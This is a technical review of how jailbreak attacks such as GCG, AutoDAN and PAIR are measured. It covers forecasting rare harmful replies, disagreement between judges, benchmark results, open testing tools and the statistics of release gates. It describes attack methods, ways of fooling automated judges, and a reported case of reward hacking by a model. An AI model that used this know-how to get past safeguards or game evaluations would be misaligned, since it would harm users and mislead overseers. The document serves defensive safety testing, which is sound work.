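Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. On Qwen2.5-3B, the locally fitted exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred. Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glass, gives each goal a barrier drawn from a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely resistant goals than a Beta distribution does. Fitted to at most 100 tries, it predicted the share of unbroken goals at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. The Beta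 forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. Feng and colleagues' simpler formula is probably good enough for a tenfold extrapolation, but for a hundredfold one the assumption about resistant goals starts to matter.

Biroli also found that a short list of goals can distort the curve. Once attacks have succeeded on every goal but the hardest, the rest of the curve depends on that goal alone and follows the (1 − p)ᴺ rule. A forecast extrapolated from this part would only describe how the model handles that one request.

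Even an accurate forecast only predicts what the judge will flag. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B, the main judge flagged 4.4% of replies and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind human check, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were rated harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier. The forecasts were accurate with either judge, but the levels they predicted were very different.

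None of this applies directly to the three attacks in a typical gate. Biroli says the model doesn't describe iterative attacks such as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. A tester could treat each PAIR stream as one attempt and apply Feng and colleagues' formula to the streams, but would need to check the forecast against a longer run.

### Forecasting requests that nobody has tested

A deployed model also receives far more requests than any test contains. If request i has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply among n requests is

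1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of jailbreaking the model, the chance that at least one of a million requests succeeds is about 63%. A test of 1,000 such requests would find no successful jailbreaks 99.9% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a simple count of failures leaves out. They measure the probability pᵢ for every test request, including those that produced no harmful reply, and track how the highest values grow with the size of the test. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the top scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

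For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

In a test of the method, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.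 A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only a factor of 1.5.

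The forecasts will probably fail when future requests differ in kind from the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew the tested and future requests from the same source, and they say that real attackers may adapt to the model. The forecasts extend a line fitted to ten points, so they also depend on which requests happened to be in the test. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, while a popular service handles billions of requests a day.

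Finding rare harmful replies can take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. False positives could inflate such figures, since wrongly marking an average of one reply in 10,000 as harmful would be enough to flag most requests.

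The team reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful replies, sampled k replies x₁ to xₖ from it, and gave each one a weight:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P_target(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)] × J(xᵢ)

A harmful reply sampled from an unsafe version of the model counts as a thousandth of a success if that version is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as the real model. This method matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has.

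The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. A fixed list with one wording per goal can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of a goal's risk. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, but this was an easy test because both groups came from a random split of a single collection.

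*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that an optimised attack can find where a model fails without showing how likely ordinary prompts are to cause that failure. Jones and colleagues add that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt. A GCG success rate of 40% is therefore little help in estimating how many of a million users will get a harmful answer.

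OpenAI has tried to forecast that kind of rate directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, mostly because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the real environment.

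The comparison with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are deliberately difficult because they use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, is especially relevant to a gate. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would equal its predecessor's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

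Simulation is also poor at detecting the rarest behaviour. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. The replayed conversations come from people talking to the old model, so they can't include jailbreaks that attackers will design for the new one.

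## Head-to-head benchmarks and studies of the judges

Most published success rates are hard to compare because the tests differ in several ways. A few studies avoid much of this problem by running several attacks on the same goals, or by giving the same replies to several judges. In these studies, the choice of judge can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack, and a different judge can change which attack looks strongest.

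### What a judge looks for

The simplest judge is the list of refusal phrases that the GCG and genetic AutoDAN papers used. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict for the same reply, but it counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, even a useless one.

A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled replies to return a verdict. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. Their weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the scoring years later.

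A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if it is given the goal, the reply and a rubric (written scoring instructions). Under PAIR's rubric, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 for how far a reply violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. Safety training can also make a model refuse to judge. When Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench, they found that Llama-3-8B often refused, and that Llama-3-70B often refused until they rewrote the instructions.

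Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT rubric to measure how much a reply would help an attacker. The judging model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. A confident but empty reply, rated 1 and 3, scores 0.25.

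HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code that doesn't run, because Mazeika and colleagues want to measure a model's safety separately from its ability. StrongREJECT treats a useless answer as no better for the attacker than a refusal, so its scores are probably closer to the danger a model poses today. HarmBench's rule may suit a developer who tests successive versions of a model, since the next version may be able to do properly what this one attempts badly.

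### Judges compared with people

For the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 replies to AdvBench goals, about half of them jailbreaks. The experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. The JailbreakBench team used 300 replies, of which 200 were replies to jailbreak prompts made with PAIR, GCG and a random-search attack, and 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. In the table, a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counted as a jailbreak.

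| Judge | PAIR paper: false positives | PAIR paper: jailbreaks missed | JailbreakBench: false positives | JailbreakBench: jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 23% | 16% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | not tested | not tested | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 16% | 7% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with a rubric | not tested | not tested | 11.6% | 5.5% |

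The phrase list's false positive rate nearly tripled between the two tests, although the rule was the same. The 100 harmless examples probably explain most of the increase, because normal answers to harmless questions contain no refusal. They also account for many of the HarmBench classifier's false positives. So a judge's error rate may differ greatly from one set of replies to another.

Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge in the PAIR experiments because its weights are public and because they thought avoiding false positives was more important than avoiding misses. That is sensible for researchers who don't want to exaggerate their attack, but misses matter more in a release gate because they make the model look safer than it is.

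The effect of a judge's misses also depends on the attack. If an attack produces one reply per goal, a judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks should rarely give a success rate much above 53%. PAIR still scored 88% on Vicuna under Llama Guard because it keeps searching until the judge accepts a reply. The misses mostly lengthen the search when the target is easy to jailbreak, but a search against a harder target may find only one real jailbreak, which the judge may reject.

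Souly and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They had five people rate 1,361 replies, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and treated the median rating as the correct answer. The replies came from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, including one without safety training.

| Judge | Average score minus people's | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people's ordering of the jailbreaks |
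|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's rubric | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column uses replies from GPT-3.5 only. The negative correlation for refusal phrases means that this judge tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people found them less effective. The same team designed StrongREJECT and the task for the human raters, so StrongREJECT may have done well partly because the two share a definition of success. HarmBench's classifier did almost as well without that advantage.

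The average errors make the judges look more accurate than they are. The averages imply that people rated about three-quarters of the replies completely harmless, so a judge could get a fairly low average error by flagging almost nothing. The moderation tool's average error was about the same as that of PAIR's rubric, but on the replies that people considered at least partly harmful, its error was 0.76, compared with 0.22 for PAIR's rubric.

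Souly and colleagues think many judges overrate jailbreaks because the prompts that get past refusals also make the model's answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, so that refusals couldn't affect the result. The jailbreaks that got the fewest refusals from other models tended to get poorer answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions. A judge that checks only for refusals counts these poorer answers as full successes.

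Some jailbreaks still did well under the stricter scoring. The most effective of the 37 methods tried on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, including PAIR, used one language model to attack another. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 but not on the two newer models. Choosing the best of the 37 methods for each request gave an average score of 0.95 or more on all three models.

### Eight attacks under three judges

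In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench goals. Besides GCG, PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN, they tested translation into rarely used languages, DeepInception's fictional framing, harmful example conversations, persuasion techniques and repeated rewriting.

They scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. Under the rubric, a goal counted as a success if the score exceeded 0.5. The table gives the mean over the three models, followed in brackets by the rates on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen3.

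| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 91% (88, 96, 90) | 46% (60, 44, 34) | 21% (8, 34, 20) |
| GCG | 66% (34, 90, 74) | 21% (4, 36, 24) | 27% (18, 34, 28) |
| AutoDAN | 63% (4, 100, 86) | 7% (0, 4, 16) | 37% (0, 64, 46) |
| Request alone | 13% (0, 30, 8) | 1% (0, 4, 0) | 8% (0, 24, 0) |

PAIR ranks first among the three attacks when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counts as a success, but last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. A likely reason is that PAIR rewrites the request and can drift into asking for something harmless, which the model then answers. GCG and AutoDAN keep the original request in the prompt. PAIR also had more chances to pass the phrase test, because it produced several candidate replies per goal and needed only one to pass, while GCG and AutoDAN produced one.

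The other attacks' success rates varied even more between judges. Translation had the highest rate of all eight attacks under refusal phrases (96.0%) and the lowest under the StrongREJECT-style judge (2.7%). The classifier was stricter or more lenient than the StrongREJECT-style judge depending on the attack. It gave translation 62.7% but counted no successes for DeepInception, which the StrongREJECT-style judge scored at 37.3%. Persuasion had the highest rate under the StrongREJECT-style judge (52.7%) but only 6.7% under the classifier.

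The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but weak evidence about which attack is best, because the budgets were very unequal. PAIR had at most nine tries per goal instead of its usual 90, while GCG ran 250 steps of 512 candidates, half its usual number of steps. PAIR might have ranked higher with a larger budget. A larger budget probably explains why it did so much better in Souly and colleagues' tests, where GCG was also at a disadvantage because it could attack the closed models only with suffixes transferred from other models.

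The gap between PAIR and GCG under the StrongREJECT-style judge is also small (31 against 40 successes out of 150 attempts). It could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment. AutoDAN's lead is larger, but it comes entirely from Vicuna and Qwen3, and AutoDAN had no successes on Llama-2.

Nguyen and colleagues also had no independent human labels, so they can't say which judge was right. They used the StrongREJECT rubric with a different judging model, so the accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured may not apply. Qwen3-30B also judged PAIR's attempts during the search. This should, if anything, have helped PAIR under the final judge, so it doesn't explain why PAIR came last.

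In their test of a hundred plain replies per request, one of the researchers read the replies and put the success rate at about 42%. Checking for refusal phrases gave 100%, the classifier gave 80% and the StrongREJECT-style judge gave 50%. The researcher's estimate was informal and was the closest they came to a human check, but it suggests that the StrongREJECT-style judge was much more accurate than the other two methods, and that repeating a request does get some harmful answers.

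### When the attack's own judge is wrong

Taking the verdict of PAIR's own judge as the final result means counting that judge's mistakes too. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (June 2026), Soosahabi and Namsani checked how often this happens. They ran PAIR on 50 AdvBench goals against Vicuna-13B and against a Llama 3 model with its refusals suppressed. A filter in front of each model replaced any reply it classified as harmful with a refusal.

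PAIR reported 8 successes on Vicuna and 12 on the other model. Two newer language models then reviewed the replies, and a person settled their disagreements. Of the reported successes, 3 of the 8 on Vicuna and 7 of the 12 on the other model were false. The numbers are small, and the filter probably raised the share of errors by removing many of the replies that would have been real successes. But the same conditions apply when a release gate tests a product with its filters on.

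The second half of the experiment shows how much the style of replies can mislead an automated judge. Soosahabi and Namsani replaced the filter's refusals with friendly, cooperative text that contained nothing harmful. PAIR then reported 43 successes out of 50 on Vicuna and 47 on the other model, all of them false. A release gate that didn't check these results would have recorded success rates of 86% and 94% for systems that gave PAIR no harmful answers. This is an extreme case, because Soosahabi and Namsani designed the defence to fool judges.

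### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks released in early 2024 were meant to standardise evaluation. Mazeika and colleagues, who created one of them, HarmBench, had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Changing the number of tokens a model generated could change the success rate by up to 30 percentage points when the judge was a phrase list. HarmBench set the length at 512 tokens, made each model always choose its most probable token, and supplied a common classifier. It also reserved 410 of its 510 behaviours for final testing, with instructions not to tune attacks or defences on them.

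Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and no model did well against all the attacks. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters much more than size. This is another reason to doubt Tan and colleagues' later suggestion that larger models resist GCG better.

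They also trained a version of Mistral-7B to refuse GCG attacks, updating the attacks against it throughout training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training helped against every attack they tried, but less against PAIR and TAP, which work very differently from GCG. So if a developer trains a model against one attack and uses the same attack as the release gate, the model's score will probably improve more than its general robustness.

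JailbreakBench, which appeared shortly afterwards, put more emphasis on letting others check results. Chao and colleagues published the attack prompts and the models' replies, along with a public leaderboard and a fixed judge, Llama-3-70B. They barred submitters from using that judge during the search, since an attack tuned against it might exploit its mistakes.

The benchmark's own results also suggest that changing the judge can change which attack scores higher. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, PAIR scored 69% and GCG 80%. In the PAIR paper, which used the same 100 goals, version of Vicuna and attack settings but had Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR scored 88% and GCG 56%. These were separate runs, so the judge may not account for the whole difference, but it is the most obvious thing that changed.

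On JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded against Llama-2 on 0% of the goals and GCG on 3%. A third attack, which combined a carefully designed prompt with random search, succeeded on 90% of the same goals. A developer who had used only PAIR and GCG as a release gate would have passed a model that a different attack could usually jailbreak. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the benchmark's harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of its apparent safety was just a general tendency to refuse.

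Fixed prompts lose their value once they are public. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts, from 47% on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had patched its models. Those prompts had mostly stopped working, but only a new search would show whether the models had become more resistant to GCG itself.

### The MLCommons benchmark

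MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, produced a more recent comparison. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems in October 2026. They chose the systems mainly by number of downloads, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The test used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Every system received each request both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques.

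The main result is the Resilience Gap, which is the fall in the rate of safe responses under attack:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across all systems, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The plain requests serve as a baseline, so that an attack doesn't get credit for harmful answers the model would have given anyway. They also show where safety training has the most effect. For violent crime, 1.56% of responses to plain requests were unsafe (3 out of 192), but the rate rose to 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

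The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters by the benchmark's count, had an average gap of about 21 points. This implies the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

A negative gap could mean that a system recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it. But the system may also have failed to understand a disguised request, or the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues can't tell which happened. Recognising jailbreaks would be a strength, although a system that refuses anything resembling one might also refuse harmless requests written in an unusual style.

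The benchmark's weakest part is its judge, a set of language models that score whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. Against 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreak prompts, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms to reduce misses, the opposite of the choice in the PAIR paper. The human labels are also limited, because a single person assigned all but the first 40. Nine people labelled those 40 and mostly agreed on the final verdict.

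These error rates can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe system would have an unsafe rate of about 38%, about twice the 18.65% average reported under attack. Most of the benchmark's responses are presumably plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the labelled ones. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results, and it is unclear how many of the responses counted in the 18.65% were actually unsafe. The gap may also be too large if the judge has a higher false alarm rate on the odd responses that jailbreaks produce.

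Maple and colleagues therefore warn against reading the unsafe rates as exact figures, and they grade each system relative to a reference system. This accounts for errors that affect all systems equally. A large difference between two systems, such as a smaller and a larger one here, is reasonable evidence that one is weaker against the same known attacks. The comparison includes only three smaller systems, too few to conclude much about small models in general. A small difference could arise because the judge grades one system's style of reply more accurately than another's.

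The rates are also a poor guide to how often real users would get harmful answers, because the team selected requests that at least two of twelve screening systems had answered unsafely but most had handled safely, and people then picked those that were easy to rewrite as jailbreaks. The overall figure averages eleven attacks of very different strength, but an attacker would drop the weak ones and keep trying the strong ones. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encodings and small changes to the text got them 12% to 15% of the time, hardly more than the plain requests did.

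The benchmark also uses jailbreak prompts prepared before the test begins. Each prompt gets a single reply and isn't revised afterwards. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR instead search for prompts that work on the particular model being tested, so a system with a small or negative Resilience Gap could still do badly against any of them.

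## Running the attacks as a release gate

A developer can turn GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR into a release gate by fixing the goals, attacks, judge and pass mark in advance and running the same test on every new version. The gate costs little compared with training a model. It is good at detecting when a change has weakened the model's refusals, but much worse at showing that the model will rarely fail after release, because a few hundred goals are too few to measure a small failure rate.

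### From a new version to a decision

The gate should run whenever the weights or the system prompt change. A safety-focused system prompt probably explains why AutoDAN did much worse against Llama-2 in later tests, so editing a few sentences could remove much of a model's resistance. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, has sample code that starts a run whenever someone proposes a change to the prompt files. Another sample stops the build if fewer than 95% of the tests pass.

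A full run could go like this:

1. Draw the goals. Most stay the same from version to version so that the results are comparable, and some are new.
2. Send every goal as a plain request, with no attack.
3. Replay stored prompts that worked on earlier versions.
4. Run fresh searches against the new version.
5. Score the replies with the judge, then have people read every reply it flags and a random sample of the rest.
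6. Compare the result with the pass mark and with the previous version's result.
7. If the version fails, block it, fix it and test it again, or waive the failure and record who did so and why.

It is easy to forget to test the plain requests. Gupta (2026), in *Jailbreaker*, describes a tool for managing such tests and recommends running this baseline next to every attack, since a model that answers the plain request would have answered without a jailbreak. Another common mistake on Gupta's list is to rerun an attack after accidentally changing the target's configuration, so the two results can't be compared.

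Reading the flagged replies is usually quick, but reading only a sample of the unflagged ones can miss harmful replies. If people read 50 of them and find nothing harmful, up to about 6% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful. Some tools support human review. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, lets a person edit the attack prompt and decide the final score, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

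A waiver can be sensible, for instance when the harmful reply only repeats what a search engine returns. But if a team grants one because the launch date can't move, the gate has no effect on the release.

The attacks differ so much in cost and access that it makes sense to run them at different times. These costs are for 100 goals, and the last two come from experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

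| When | Attack | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Stored prompts | Replies | One reply per prompt |
| Every serious candidate | PAIR | Replies, an attacker model and a judge | At most 9,000 prompts to the target |
| Before release | Genetic AutoDAN | Token probabilities | About 20 hours on one processor |
| Before release | GCG | Weights and gradients | 18 to 24 hours on one processor |

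The last two cost far more to run on a frontier model, although a developer can run searches for many goals in parallel. A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model can usually run only the first two.

PAIR is the natural choice for testing the finished product with its filters on. GCG is more informative on the model without filters, because a perplexity filter could block most of GCG's suffixes and hide how the model would have responded.

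### What the open tools run

When a test report lists "GCG", the testers may have run the search or only replayed a handful of stored suffixes. garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, includes both options, but it marks the live searches as inactive, so a default scan skips them and replays stored prompts instead.

| Attack | garak's live version | Original settings | garak's stored version |
|---|---|---|---|
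| GCG | 500 steps of 128 candidates | 500 steps of 512 candidates | 13 suffixes, each on the same 2 goals |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 25 generations, no search over words | Up to 100 generations, with a search over words | A file of prompts |
| PAIR | 2 streams, up to 10 rounds deep | 30 streams of 3 rounds | None, but there is one for TAP |

The default GCG test has 26 prompts, none of them made for the model under test. Good results on it are weak evidence that the model resists even GCG, because GCG suffixes transfer badly to many models. garak's "simple adaptive attacks" module also uses cached requests, despite its name.

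garak implements its live PAIR test as TAP with PAIR's settings, but the listed defaults include four branches per prompt and pruning, the two features TAP added to PAIR. Unless other code overrides these defaults, the test is closer to a small run of TAP. It also has only one goal by default.

garak usually judges its GCG and PAIR tests by checking replies for refusal phrases from a list, which was taken from ChatGPT conversations in the data that Vicuna's makers used. The list dates from the early days of ChatGPT, so garak will count a newer model's reply as a jailbreak if it declines in other words. garak also has a trained refusal classifier, which should handle new wording better but still doesn't check whether a reply is harmful.

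Two judges can score the same replies in opposite ways. An entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a three-prompt run of garak's stored AutoDAN test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. One judge, which checks for signs that the model has adopted the DAN character, passed all three replies. The other, which checks for refusal phrases, passed none. A model could get this result by helping without playing the character or by declining in unfamiliar words. The pass rate is 100% or 0% depending on the judge, and three replies would be too few for a gate anyway.

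PyRIT's GCG module runs a live search. Microsoft's *Generating GCG Suffixes Using Azure Machine Learning* requires a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory and labels the module experimental. A demonstration with only five steps takes 20 to 30 minutes. Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks*, another demonstration, replays a suffix made for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The target refuses with and without the suffix, but the printed output doesn't identify the target, so it may not have been Phi-3-mini.

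The attacks included in a testing tool can also change between versions. In April 2025, PyRIT had a PAIR component built on its TAP code. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, from June 2026, lists TAP but not PAIR. A developer who upgrades the tool between two model releases should check that it still runs the same attack.

Promptfoo's *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* recommends keeping GCG for dedicated research, because it takes a lot of compute and only about 2% of the suffixes it generates work on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. That advice is reasonable for someone testing a hosted model, but it applies less to a developer who has the weights and can run the search on the model itself.

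Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, complain that garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all leave the operator to choose and configure the attacks. Their company makes a competing product, but the defaults described above support their complaint. A model reported as having "passed garak" could have been tested with an hour of replayed prompts or several days of searching.

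### What a pass mark can establish

Suppose an attack has no successes on 100 goals. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If an attack succeeds on none of n goals, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is roughly 3/n. After no successes on 100 goals, the true rate could therefore still be 2% or 3%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the attack would fail on all 100 goals 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰), yet a million attempts of the same kind would produce about 5,000 jailbreaks.

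Lowering the bound to 0.5% requires testing 598 goals with no successful attacks, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995, nearly six times as many as HarmBench has. Even with that many goals, the calculation assumes they are a random sample of everything attackers will ask for, and no published list is a random sample of that kind.

Testers can miss this uncertainty if they rely on software to calculate it. According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool computes bootstrap intervals once it has at least 30 results. These intervals come from repeatedly resampling the test's own results. If none of the results is a success, every resample has a success rate of zero, so a plain bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula above is the right one in that case.

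Most gates allow a few successes. The next table gives the chance of passing a gate with 100 goals, one result per goal and a perfect judge:

| True success rate | No successes allowed | Up to five allowed (pass mark of 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 5% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 62% |
| 8% | 0.02% | 18% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 6% |

A version with a true rate of 8% should fail the 5% pass mark, but it passes 18% of the time. If the developer makes an ineffective fix after each failure and retests on new goals, the chance of passing at least once in five runs is 63%. A gate should therefore limit retests or combine the results of all runs. It can also require the upper confidence bound, rather than the measured rate, to be below 5%, which allows at most one success in 100.

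The judge's error rate can be higher than the pass mark. In the PAIR paper's test, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies. At that rate, a model that refuses everything would score 7% on average and would usually fail a 5% pass mark. It would pass by chance 29% of the time on 100 goals, and less than 1% of the time on 1,000. The error rate on plain refusals is probably lower, since they are easier to judge than the replies in that test, but a developer needs to measure it. Having people read the flagged replies also solves most of this problem.

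garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the tool's makers test its judges against labelled replies. They rank the judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are really failures) with recall (the share of failures that the judge flags). For a gate, the false positive rate is more useful, because precision depends on how many harmful replies the labelled set happens to contain. The same files also record "pass recall", the share of harmless replies that a judge correctly lets through, and one minus this is the false positive rate.

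A pass mark must also specify whether it applies to replies or to goals. In an example from garak's documentation, each of five prompts succeeds on one reply out of five. The success rate is 20% if the tester pools the replies and 100% if one successful reply is enough to count a prompt as a success. An attacker can keep trying, so the per-prompt rate is usually closer to the risk.

Finally, the pass mark should be an absolute score. garak also grades models relative to a group of other recent models, but garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that a model can get an excellent relative score with a poor absolute one if the others also did badly. A relative grade can also change when the group changes, even if the model hasn't.

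### Comparing a version with the previous one

A gate is more reliable when it compares two versions of a model, because many of its faults affect both in much the same way. The developer can also pair the two versions' results on each goal, which is more precise than comparing two percentages and shows which goals had worse results.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison. Its targets are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One might decide which department should handle a complaint. These models can't refuse, and an attack succeeds if text added to the input makes the model choose a particular wrong answer. The success rates don't measure vulnerability to jailbreaks, but the method of comparison applies directly to jailbreak testing.

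The researchers ran a separate search against two versions of a model called JEV. An attack point was one input combined with one wrong answer for the attacker to aim at. On 981 attack points, both versions had answered correctly without an attack, and the searches had these results:

| | Broke JEV 1.14 | Did not break JEV 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke JEV 1.13 | 251 | 107 |
| Did not break JEV 1.13 | 57 | 566 |

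The success rate fell from 36.5% to 31.4%. The 817 points where both versions had the same result don't affect the difference, so McNemar's test uses only the other two cells:

χ² = (107 − 57)² / (107 + 57) = 15.2

If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. Pairing also narrows the 95% interval for the improvement to between 2.6 and 7.6 points, compared with 0.9 to 9.3 when the same data are treated as two unrelated samples. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because several attack points share each input, so they aren't independent.

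A gate based only on the average would have recorded an improvement and missed the 57 points where the newer version was worse. Some of these may be due to chance, since two runs of the randomized search against the same version wouldn't succeed on exactly the same points. But the new failures were concentrated in one task, identifying a company's industry, which suggests that the newer version really is worse there. A developer can estimate the share due to chance by running the search twice on the old version and counting the points where only one run succeeds.

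With 100 goals, a paired comparison can detect only large changes. If the attacks succeeded on nine goals against only the old version and on three against only the new one, the ASR would fall by six points. Two equally vulnerable versions would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

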